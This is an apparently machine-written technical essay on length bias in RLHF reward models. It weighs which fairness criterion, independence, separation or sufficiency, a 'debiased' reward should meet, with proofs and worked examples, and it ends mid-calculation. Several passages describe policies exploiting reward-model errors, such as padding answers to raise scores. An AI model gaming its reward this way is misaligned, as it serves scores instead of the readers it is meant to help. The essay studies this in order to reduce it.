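# Which independence criterion a debiased reward model should satisfy when length is partly informative

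## Reward models, length bias and what "debiased" can mean

A reward model scores answers to a prompt. Developers train it on human preferences between answers, then use its scores to train a language model to give better ones, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model's scores often reflect surface features of an answer as well as its quality, and the most familiar of these features is length. Many reward models score long answers above short ones, and language models trained on those scores become wordier. Researchers have developed a range of methods to "debias" the reward. But longer answers are sometimes better, so length carries some information about quality, and it is not obvious how a debiased reward should depend on it.

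### From preferences to scores to a policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. A developer trains a language model to follow instructions, collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, then optimises the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers also train current models with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF mainly handles style and preferences that are hard to write down as rules, where bias in the scores is hardest to notice.

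The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a preference label that records which of the two the annotator chose. To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. In words, the probability that an annotator prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one about 73%, a gap of three about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of this loss over all pairs:

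$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one. When the rejected answer scores higher, the loss grows with the gap. Training on each pair therefore pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, most strongly when the rejected answer was furthest ahead.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons determine only differences in reward, because adding the same number to every score leaves every probability unchanged. The loss does not include the annotator's reasons, so a reward model can lower it by using any feature that helps predict the label, whether a correct date or the number of words.

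The last step trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model from which reinforcement learning starts. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and an unconstrained policy will learn to produce answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

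*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the known solution to this problem, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Small errors in the reward can therefore change these probabilities a lot. At $\beta = 0.05$, a value in the usual range, a bonus of 0.1 for the longer of two otherwise equal answers multiplies its probability relative to the shorter one by about seven.

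### Length bias

Liu and colleagues take an example from a public data set of human feedback. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One system replies only "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second reply.

That reply is correct (Zuma left office in 2018), but it is also cautious, grammatical and many times longer than the other, so the label is consistent with a preference for any of these qualities. A third reply that said only "Cyril Ramaphosa" would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs may well give that correct two-word reply a low score.

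Early studies found that reward rose strongly with answer length. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) saw this in *Loose lips sink ships* when they scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found, on three preference data sets, average correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. On web questions, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and only about 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. A policy they trained with a reward based only on closeness to a target length beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward model.

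The problem has persisted since those small models. According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training against a reward model doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on one benchmark. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a standard ranking, and found a significant length effect in all five. Several newer models, though, penalise length instead of rewarding it.

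### Where the correlation comes from

In the three data sets of Singhal and colleagues, always choosing the longer answer would have matched the preference label in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. At least four mechanisms can produce such a preference for longer answers, and we cannot tell from the percentages which of them is at work.

**Longer answers contain more useful content.** *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits an answer's quality into "desirability" (whether it is correct, consistent and not toxic) and "information mass", the amount of information in it, which rises with the word count. With GPT-4 as judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But when the researchers repeated the same answer three times, which adds length but no information, its win rate fell below that of the original.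 In this experiment, longer answers won because they contained more information. The measure of information is crude, since it includes material that the reader has no use for.

**Annotators may favour length itself.** In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, even where they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, because some of the winning answers may have been better in other respects. AI judges, which developers also use to label answers, can have the same bias. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers 419 cases in which GPT-4o and people preferred different long-form answers. In 248 of them, GPT-4o chose the longer answer over a concise one.

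**Some prompts call for long answers.** In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge AI-written work on legal tasks. One task is a transaction checklist in the form of a chart, with the parties, the action items and an estimated timeline, which can't be done well in two sentences. Other prompts, such as yes-or-no questions, call for short answers. The guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) therefore instruct annotators to rate verbosity against what the prompt leads one to expect, so two answers of the same length can receive opposite ratings. Since the two answers in a preference pair share a prompt, this makes the longer one win on some prompts and lose on others. The overall correlation between length and preference then depends on the mix of prompts the developer collected.

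**Data selection links length and preference.** One data set in Singhal and colleagues' study involved no annotators. A language model wrote the "preferred" and "rejected" answers under different instructions, for instance with an added request for unhelpful output. If that request also tends to produce short answers, length predicts the label by construction. In this data set, the longer answer was labeled preferred 63.1% of the time, and after the researchers balanced the lengths, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

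A designer would want to keep the part of the correlation that comes from useful content and from prompts that need room, because there the longer answer serves the reader better. The part that comes from accidents of data collection should be removed, because it would vanish if someone collected the data differently and it carries no information about the next user. The annotators' own taste for length is more debatable, since one could argue that it is a human preference like any other and that RLHF exists to follow human preferences. Calling length a nuisance feature, a surface property that the designer does not want to reward for its own sake, means deciding not to count this taste, and statistics can't settle whether that is right.

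Real data sets probably mix several of these mechanisms, and we cannot distinguish them using preference labels alone. Length is then partly informative, meaning that it correlates with true helpfulness but does not itself make an answer helpful.

### What to hold fixed

To claim that a reward model favours length, we have to specify what stays the same while length changes. It could be either of two things that are easy to confuse: the content (the same facts in more words) or the helpfulness (two answers that serve the reader equally well, whatever each contains).

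Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and counted a tie as the unbiased verdict. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. The scores were −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, −0.04 for GPT-4o, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B. In 25 further pairs, the shorter answer was a mechanical truncation of the longer one, and all five judges picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. So even the two judges that didn't favor padding preferred the longer answer when the extra length added content.

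A tie may not be the right verdict on a padded pair, because a reader who has to get through almost three times as many words for the same facts is worse off. When two answers have the same content, the longer one is usually less helpful, so Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 may reflect sound judgement rather than bias. If the longer answer is equally helpful, it must offer something extra that makes up for the reading time.

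Causal measurements need the same care. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite an answer so that only one attribute changes, then to rewrite the result back, and compares the rewards of the two rewrites. The rewriter's incidental edits, such as fixing typos, affect both versions and tend to cancel out. This method found a much smaller effect of length on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. When applied to length, it holds content fixed as far as the rewriter can, but it does not hold helpfulness fixed.

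Helpfulness is the better yardstick for a debiased reward, because it is what the reward should track. The direct length effect is how much the reward changes when length changes and helpfulness stays the same. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum,

$$r = a\,q + b\,\ell$$

where $q$ is helpfulness, $\ell$ is length, $a$ is positive and $b$ is the direct length effect. Real reward models are not this tidy, and $b$ may differ between a checklist and a yes-or-no question, but its sign is enough to define two errors:

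- *Under-correction* is debiasing that leaves $b$ above zero. Of two equally helpful answers the longer one still wins, so padding still pays.
- *Over-correction* is debiasing that leaves $b$ below zero. Length then costs reward at equal helpfulness, and a long answer can lose to a short one that is slightly worse.

(Lamparth and colleagues use "overcorrection" differently, for a correction after which the trained policy's true reward falls while no other surface feature takes over.)

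Fein and colleagues found length bias in both directions in reward models that are in use. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they prepared a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a wordy correct one (477 words), and counted how often the reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance with the concise solution but usually preferred the wordy one to the incorrect answer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against a preference for verbosity, were more likely to score a shorter, incorrect solution above a correct one when the correct one was padded. A reward model that prefers a wrong answer because the right one is wordy looks over-corrected. Helpfulness involves more than correctness, and a pupil may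 reasonably like the 477-word solution less than the concise one, but it is hard to see how it could be worse than a wrong answer.

### One word, several conditions

Researchers mean different things when they call a reward "debiased". Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference to the reward when correctness is fixed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, reserve the word for counterfactual invariance, meaning that an answer's reward would not change if its length were different and everything not caused by length stayed the same. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the average reward at each length and subtract it. They assume that answers of different lengths are equally good on average, and if that holds, removing all dependence on length does no harm.

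When length is partly informative, a reward that tracks helpfulness perfectly, with $b$ at exactly zero, is still higher on average for longer answers, and equalizing those averages pushes $b$ below zero. The same problem arises in research on fairness in machine learning, with group membership in place of length, and that research offers three rival conditions: independence, separation and sufficiency. If length had nothing to do with quality, a perfect reward would satisfy all three. Because length is partly informative, a definition of "debiased" has to specify which of them the reward model should satisfy.

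## Independence, separation and sufficiency, and why they conflict

The three conditions became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants in American courts for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same in both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found both patterns in records from one county, where 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. She also proved that when the rates differ, an imperfect tool that meets Northpointe's standard must fail ProPublica's.

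A reward model is in the same position as COMPAS whenever long answers are good more often than short ones.

### The three criteria

*Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) reduces the dozens of fairness criteria in the literature to three. These criteria involve a score $S$ (the COMPAS rating), a group $G$ (the defendant's race) and an outcome $Y$ that the score should predict (whether the defendant reoffends). The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

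- *Independence*, $S \perp G$: the scores have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision this is demographic parity, meaning that the same share of each group gets a yes.
- *Separation*, $S \perp G \mid Y$: among people with the same outcome, the scores have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision this is equalised odds, meaning equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. ProPublica's complaint was that COMPAS violated it.
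- *Sufficiency*, $Y \perp G \mid S$: among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in every group. Northpointe's defence appealed to a version of this. Calibration within groups asks for slightly more, namely that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome, in each group separately. Relabelling each score with its observed outcome rate turns any score that satisfies sufficiency into a calibrated one.

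For a reward model, the reward $R$ replaces the score, length $L$ replaces the group, and true helpfulness or quality $Q$ replaces the outcome.

| Criterion | Statement | Requirement on answers to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | $R \perp L$ | The reward has the same distribution at every length |
| Separation | $R \perp L \mid Q$ | Among equally helpful answers, the reward does not depend on length |
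| Sufficiency | $Q \perp L \mid R$ | Among answers with equal reward, length carries no further information about helpfulness |

In the weighted sum $r = aq + b\ell$, separation means that the direct length effect $b$ is zero.

The restriction to answers "to the same prompt" matters because only differences in reward within a prompt affect the reward model's predictions. The model could add 5 to the score of every answer to a legal question without changing any prediction. If legal questions tend to get long answers, that shift would create a correlation between reward and length across the data set, even though no long answer's score had risen relative to a shorter answer to the same question.

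### What changes when lengths replace groups

A fairness audit compares two or three groups, but answers come in thousands of lengths, and few share exactly the same one. Researchers therefore tend to check a summary, such as the correlation between reward and length, which is weaker than the full condition. A reward that penalised very short and very long answers alike could have zero correlation with length and still depend on it heavily. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a general version of this for two groups: when a score can take infinitely many values, matching the groups' rates at a finite number of thresholds does not guarantee independence or separation.

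Researchers in educational testing had already written the criteria as correlations, which also suit a continuous attribute. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, describe how Richard Darlington did this in 1971 for test scores and a "culture variable". With length in place of culture, and $\rho$ for the correlation between two variables, his versions are:

$$\text{independence: } \rho_{LR} = 0 \qquad \text{separation: } \rho_{LR} = \rho_{LQ}\,\rho_{RQ} \qquad \text{sufficiency: } \rho_{LR} = \frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\rho_{RQ}}$$

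The formulas for separation and sufficiency match the full conditions only if the variables are jointly normal, but they show how the criteria rank by the correlation they require between reward and length. Suppose longer answers tend to be better and the reward tracks quality imperfectly. Independence then allows no correlation between reward and length, separation requires some, and sufficiency requires a stronger one than that between quality and length. If length tracks quality better than the reward does, the reward cannot make length redundant as a predictor of quality, and the formula for sufficiency gives an impossible correlation above 1.

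The developer of a reward model never observes helpfulness itself, only preference labels or an AI judge's verdicts, whereas a court eventually learns whether a defendant was arrested again. Separation and sufficiency therefore both need a stand-in for quality. Independence is surely popular in part because it can be checked without one.

Under a 1979 definition, a test question is unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. This is separation applied to a single question. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that testers, who could not observe ability directly, instead compared people with the same total score, even though that score included the question being checked.

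The same substitution can lead a developer to under-correct for length. Suppose annotators like length for its own sake, so their ratings measure helpfulness plus a bonus for length. A reward that satisfies separation with respect to those ratings will contain the same bonus, so it will pass the test even though its direct length effect is positive.

In the fairness debate, people defend independence by arguing that all groups have an equal claim to jobs or loans, and some laws require it. The case for separation is often about who is harmed by mistakes. These arguments don't apply to reward models, because a 400-word answer has no claim to equal treatment with a 100-word answer. The criterion can instead be judged by whether the reward leads to answers that serve the reader. This makes the choice easier than it was for researchers on test fairness, who, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell,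 spent decades without agreeing on a criterion, partly because each one reflected different values. Reward models are harder in another respect, because a policy can write longer answers whenever length raises the reward, while a defendant cannot change race to get a lower risk score.

### Why no two can hold together

The proofs below follow Barocas and colleagues, with length in place of group. They all assume that length and quality are dependent, and each pair of criteria needs different additional conditions. Sums stand for integrals where a variable is continuous.

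**Independence and sufficiency.** This conflict needs no further assumption. The distribution of quality at a given length is an average over the rewards that answers of that length receive:

$$P(q \mid \ell) = \sum_r P(q \mid r, \ell)\,P(r \mid \ell) = \sum_r P(q \mid r)\,P(r) = P(q)$$

The second step uses sufficiency to drop $\ell$ from the first factor and independence to drop it from the second. Quality therefore does not depend on length, which contradicts the assumption. If a given reward corresponds to the same distribution of quality at every length, and every length has the same distribution of rewards, then every length must have the same distribution of quality.

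Many debiasing methods aim only for zero correlation between reward and length. Even this weaker requirement still conflicts with sufficiency if average quality is a linear function of the reward, as it is when the reward is calibrated. Sufficiency then makes the covariance of quality with length a fixed multiple of the covariance of reward with length, so if one is zero, so is the other.

**Independence and separation.** Here the proof needs a binary outcome (an answer is either good or bad) and an informative reward, meaning one that is not independent of quality. Write $p_\ell$ for the share of good answers at length $\ell$. Under separation, the rewards at that length are a mixture:

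$$P(r \mid \ell) = p_\ell\,P(r \mid \text{good}) + (1-p_\ell)\,P(r \mid \text{bad})$$

Independence requires this to be the same at any two lengths $\ell$ and $\ell'$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$(p_\ell - p_{\ell'})\,\big[P(r \mid \text{good}) - P(r \mid \text{bad})\big] = 0$$

Since quality depends on length, $p_\ell$ and $p_{\ell'}$ differ for some pair of lengths. The bracketed term must then be zero for every $r$, so good and bad answers have the same distribution of rewards, and the reward carries no information about quality.

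With three grades of quality, independence and separation can both hold. Suppose short answers are poor, fair and good in 20%, 50% and 30% of cases, and long answers in 25%, 25% and 50%. Regardless of length, a reward model gives a high reward to no poor answers, 80% of fair ones and all good ones, so separation holds. Independence also holds, because 70% of both short and long answers get a high reward, even though the long ones are better on average. But this requires the grade proportions and reward rates to balance exactly. If average reward rises linearly with quality, separation gives a higher average reward to whichever length has the higher average quality, so the two criteria conflict for any number of grades.

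**Separation and sufficiency.** This proof needs positivity: every combination of length, reward and quality must occur with some probability. Separation implies $P(\ell \mid r, q) = P(\ell \mid q)$, and sufficiency implies $P(\ell \mid r, q) = P(\ell \mid r)$, so for every combination of $r$ and $q$

$$P(\ell \mid q) = P(\ell \mid r)$$

If $r$ is fixed while $q$ varies, the right-hand side stays the same, so the left-hand side must too, and length is independent of quality after all.

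Positivity allows $q$ to vary while $r$ stays fixed. A perfect reward rules this out, because each reward value goes with a single level of quality, and it satisfies both separation and sufficiency. For a binary outcome, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that this is the only exception. With graded quality there are others. For example, a reward that only distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and did so without error, would satisfy both criteria if length were informative about correctness but not about quality within either group.

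The most accurate score computable from the available evidence is the expected outcome given that evidence. Barocas and colleagues show that this score satisfies sufficiency. Sufficiency generally conflicts with separation, so the score usually violates separation. If a reward model cannot fully verify an answer, and long answers are more often good, its best estimate of quality will use length as evidence. It will then tend to score the longer of two equally helpful answers higher.

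Ordinary training also tends to produce sufficiency without an explicit constraint, provided the model can detect the group, and length is very easy to detect. A developer who defines "debiased" as sufficiency may therefore find little to change, at least when the labels themselves are the measure of quality.

### The theorems of Kleinberg and Chouldechova

The best-known result of this kind uses a weaker condition than separation. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) consider two groups, a binary outcome and scores between 0 and 1. They ask for calibration within each group and for two "balance" conditions. The average score must be the same in both groups among people with the outcome, and also among people without it. They prove that all three conditions can hold only if the evidence allows perfect prediction or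 the outcome is equally common in both groups (equal base rates).

The proof takes a few lines. Let $p_t$ be the base rate in group $t$, $x$ the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. By the balance conditions, $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, so

$$(1-p_t)\,x + p_t\,y = p_t \qquad \text{for } t = 1, 2$$

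If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and many solutions exist, including the uninformative one that gives everybody the same score. If the base rates differ, subtracting one equation from the other leaves $y - x = 1$. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is perfect prediction. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), which gives a similar algebraic proof, points out that the argument does not require knowing how many people in each group have the outcome. The conflict therefore also holds for rewards when nobody can observe quality.

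Preference pairs fit this setting well, because one of the two answers is better and one is longer. The outcome is that the first answer is better, and the two groups are pairs in which the first answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. If the longer answer is truly better in 60% of pairs, whether it comes first or second, the base rates are 60% and 40%. The two exceptions to the conflict are then a reward model that always recognises the better answer, and a world in which longer answers are better exactly half the time. No reward model is that accurate, and annotators in the two human-labelled data sets of Singhal and colleagues chose the longer answer more than half the time, though annotators' preferences are not the same as true quality.

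Chouldechova's version concerns yes-or-no verdicts and follows from an identity that links four quantities within a group:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive verdicts that are correct. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the first factor, $p/(1-p)$, is about 1.6 times as large for Black defendants, so their false positive rate would be too.

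A reward model that errs in 20% of the pairs in which the longer answer is better, and in 20% of those in which the shorter one is better, satisfies separation. But it is right in 86% of the pairs in which it picks the longer answer and only 73% of those in which it picks the shorter one, so someone who knows its verdict can still learn from the lengths how likely it is to be right. If the model instead erred in 10% of the pairs in which the longer answer is better and 28% of those in which the shorter one is better, it would be right about 83% of the time whichever answer it picked. That would satisfy sufficiency, but most people who saw those two error rates would call the model biased towards length.

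### What independence costs in accuracy

The proofs show that a useful reward cannot satisfy independence together with either of the other criteria, but not how much damage independence does. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, give a lower limit. If a yes-or-no predictor satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

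$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \;\geq\; |p_0 - p_1|$$

If 60% of a group have the outcome and the predictor predicts it for 50%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general, each group's error rate is at least the gap between its base rate and its share of positive predictions. Under parity, that share is the same number $s$ for both groups, so if their base rates are $p_0$ and $p_1$, their error rates sum to at least $|s-p_0| + |s-p_1|$, which cannot be smaller than $|p_0-p_1|$.

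In the pairs with base rates of 60% and 40%, a judge whose verdict is independent of which answer is longer must have two error rates that add up to at least 20%. If the longer answer comes first as often as second, the judge errs on at least 10% of pairs.

The condition about order is needed because Zhao and Gordon's limit gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. If the longer answer came first in 90% of pairs, a judge could pick the first answer 60% of the time in both groups and make no errors in the large group and 20% in the small one, for an overall error rate of 2%. An ordinary reward model can't do this because it scores each answer separately, without information about their order. Independence then requires the longer answer to win exactly half the time, and the 10% minimum error applies whatever the order.

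A reward model would reach that minimum only if it could identify the better answer in every pair and still chose the worse one in one sixth of the pairs in which the longer answer is better. Real reward models make many other errors, so the limit is less informative for them. If a model already errs on 25% of pairs, a minimum of 10% does not show that independence would increase its error rate.

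Zhao and Gordon's experiment on census data gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by enforcing independence. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. They trained one neural network to make the prediction and a second to recover the person's sex from the first network's internal features, and they penalised the first network when the second succeeded. A moderate penalty cut the gap in positive predictions between men and women from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points and raised the overall error only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong cut the gap by only a further 0.4 points, while the error rose to 20.1%. This is a single data set, however, and the task has little to do with judging answers.

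In Singhal and colleagues' two human-labelled data sets, the longer answer won 55.7% and 59.6% of pairs. A reward that is independent of length must therefore disagree with at least 5.7% and 9.6% of the preference labels, respectively. That disagreement is a mistake only to the extent that the longer answers were more useful and did not just suit the annotators' taste.

### When the dependence is weak

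Practitioners could reply that nobody needs exact equality, and that a reward might satisfy all the criteria closely enough if length is only slightly informative.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, defend this position for the fairness setting. They counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that two groups could have if each measure only had to match between the groups within a tolerance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, many combinations were possible as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and the most were possible when both base rates were close to 50%. The pairs with base rates of 60% and 40% are at the edge of that range but are centred on 50%.

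Bell and colleagues then searched five real data sets for selections of people that met the relaxed criteria without a loss of precision. In the New York employment data, where base rates were 44.3% for women and 48.7% for men, they found such a selection at every size. In the data on a German exam in Ukraine, where base rates were 27.0% for rural pupils and 8.6% for urban pupils, they found none at any size. Their search used the true outcomes, so it shows that acceptable selections exist but not that a model could learn to make them.

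The reply works for separation and sufficiency. Suppose a reward model errs in 10% of pairs where the longer answer is better and 15% of pairs where the shorter answer is better. It is right 90% of the time when it prefers the longer answer and 85% of the time when it prefers the shorter one. Both gaps are five points, which many developers would accept.

It works much less well for independence, which Bell and colleagues did not include among their criteria. The reward model just described prefers the longer answer in 60% of pairs, where independence demands 50%. Matsui Smola and Smola show how the violations trade off against each other:

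- *Independence with calibration.* The gap between the groups' average scores, plus the difference between their calibration errors, is at least the gap in base rates. With a gap of 20 points, a tolerance of five on each average score's calibration and five on the gap between them adds up to only 15, so the two criteria cannot both hold even approximately. The tolerance would have to be nearly seven points.
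- *Independence with separation.* The gap in yes verdicts plus the larger gap in error rates is at least the gap in base rates times the predictor's signal, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With five points allowed for each, the signal is at most 0.5. A reward model that met both tolerances could be right in only about three quarters of pairs.

These limits shrink in proportion to the gap in base rates, so if longer answers were better in 52% of pairs, the choice of criterion would hardly affect accuracy. But strong dependence in opposite directions can partly cancel out in an average over all pairs. Suppose half of the prompts call for detail and the other half call for brevity. The longer answer is better in 90% of pairs in the first half and 30% in the second, so the overall figure is again 60%. If a developer makes the reward independent of length within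 each kind of prompt, the reward model must err on at least 40% of the first kind of pairs and 20% of the second. That averages 30%, compared with 10% if the reward only has to be independent of length over all pairs. A developer would therefore have to measure dependence separately for each kind of prompt before relying on it being weak.

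## The three criteria worked through with numbers

This example uses a large pool of answers to one prompt. Each answer has a true helpfulness $Q$, a length $L$ and a reward $r$, all standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the pool. The three are jointly normal, so every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Helpfulness has a correlation of 0.4 with length, so longer answers tend to be better, and a correlation of 0.7 with the reward. If the average answer has 300 words and the standard deviation is 100 words, a 500-word answer has $L = 2$.

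A correlation of 0.4 is fairly high. It means the longer of two randomly drawn answers is better 63% of the time. In Singhal and colleagues' two human-labelled data sets, the correlations would be about 0.18 and 0.30 if the preference labels measured helpfulness perfectly.

### The correlation that each criterion requires

The only number not yet set is $c$, the correlation between reward and length. For jointly normal variables, independence is the same as zero correlation. Reward and length are therefore conditionally independent given helpfulness if the reward, minus the part that helpfulness predicts, is uncorrelated with length.

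- *Independence* requires $c = 0$.
- *Separation* holds helpfulness fixed. The best prediction of the reward from helpfulness is $0.7Q$, and the remainder $r - 0.7Q$ has a covariance of $c - 0.7 \times 0.4$ with length. This is zero when $c = 0.28$.
- *Sufficiency* holds the reward fixed. The best prediction of helpfulness from the reward is $0.7r$, and the remainder $Q - 0.7r$ has a covariance of $0.4 - 0.7c$ with length. This is zero when $c = 0.4/0.7 = 0.57$.

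In this pool, then, a reward with no length bias would still correlate with length at 0.28. Fein and colleagues measured rank correlations of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.37 for three uncorrected reward models on RewardBench 2, a common test set. Whether such figures indicate bias depends on how much better the longer answers in the test set are.

### The direct length effect

A regression of the reward on helpfulness and length gives the direct length effect $b$:

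$$r = aQ + bL + e$$

where $e$ is the part of the reward that neither variable predicts. Taking the covariance of both sides with $Q$ and then with $L$ gives two equations:

$$a + 0.4\,b = 0.7, \qquad 0.4\,a + b = c$$

Their solution is

$$a = \frac{0.7 - 0.4\,c}{0.84}, \qquad b = \frac{c - 0.28}{0.84}$$

where 0.84 is $1 - 0.4^2$. The last column of the table concerns two equally helpful answers, one of them 200 words longer than the other, and gives the chance that the longer one gets the higher reward.

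| Criterion | Correlation of reward and length | Weight on helpfulness, $a$ | Direct length effect, $b$ | Longer answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 0.83 | −0.33 | 23% |
| Separation | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0 | 50% |
| Sufficiency | 0.57 | 0.56 | +0.35 | 78% |

Independence over-corrects here and sufficiency under-corrects, by almost the same amount.

Under independence, length has a negative weight so that the average reward is equal at every length. An answer one standard deviation longer than average is, on average, 0.4 more helpful. With a weight of 0.83 on helpfulness, this adds 0.33 to its reward, and the length term subtracts the same amount. Every long answer gets a deduction for its length, including those that are no better than the short ones.

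Under sufficiency the sign is positive because the reward model is unsure. Suppose that it reads each answer and forms an impression $X$, equal to the true helpfulness plus random noise that has nothing to do with length. If the noise has a variance of 1.30, the best estimate of helpfulness is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid X, L] = 0.39\,X + 0.61\,(0.4\,L)$$

This is a weighted average of the impression and the typical helpfulness at that length. An answer that makes an average impression but is 100 words longer than average gets an estimate of +0.24, since long answers are usually good and the impression may be wrong. Dividing the estimate by its standard deviation, 0.7, gives the weights of 0.56 and 0.35 in the table.

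Under sufficiency, the direct effect of length on reward shrinks as the reward model becomes more accurate, because length adds less evidence about helpfulness. If the reward's correlation with helpfulness rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the effect falls from 0.35 to 0.10. Under independence, one standard deviation of length lowers the reward as much as 0.4 standard deviations of helpfulness raise it, whatever the model's accuracy.

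Giving all three rewards the same correlation of 0.7 with helpfulness also hides a difference in cost, because a model that reads answers equally well in each case would not reach 0.7 under every criterion. With the noisy impression just described, the best available reward has these correlations with helpfulness:

- 0.70 under sufficiency, where it combines the impression with length. It puts the worse of two answers ahead in 25.3% of pairs.
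- 0.66 under separation, where it uses the impression alone and errs in 27.1% of pairs.
- 0.57 under independence, where it uses $X - 0.4L$ and errs in 30.5% of pairs.

So ignoring length as evidence lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, and removing its correlation with the reward lowers it by a further 3.4. For a developer who worries about padding, the first loss seems worth accepting. The second is harder to justify, since it comes from penalizing long answers that are just as helpful as shorter ones.

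### What zero correlation costs a perfect reward

Now suppose the reward model could predict $Q$ exactly. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) points out that, of the three criteria, only independence rules out a perfect score. The Gaussian example shows how far from perfect a score must be to satisfy independence.

To find the best reward with zero correlation, split helpfulness into a part that length predicts and a remainder:

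$$Q = 0.4\,L + U, \qquad U = Q - 0.4\,L$$

The remainder $U$ is uncorrelated with length and has a variance of 0.84. If a reward is also uncorrelated with length, its covariance with $Q$ comes entirely from $U$, and it can be no larger than the product of the standard deviations of the reward and of $U$. It reaches that maximum when the reward is a multiple of $U$. The best choice is therefore $Q - 0.4L$, and its correlation with helpfulness is

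$$\sqrt{1 - 0.4^2} = 0.917$$

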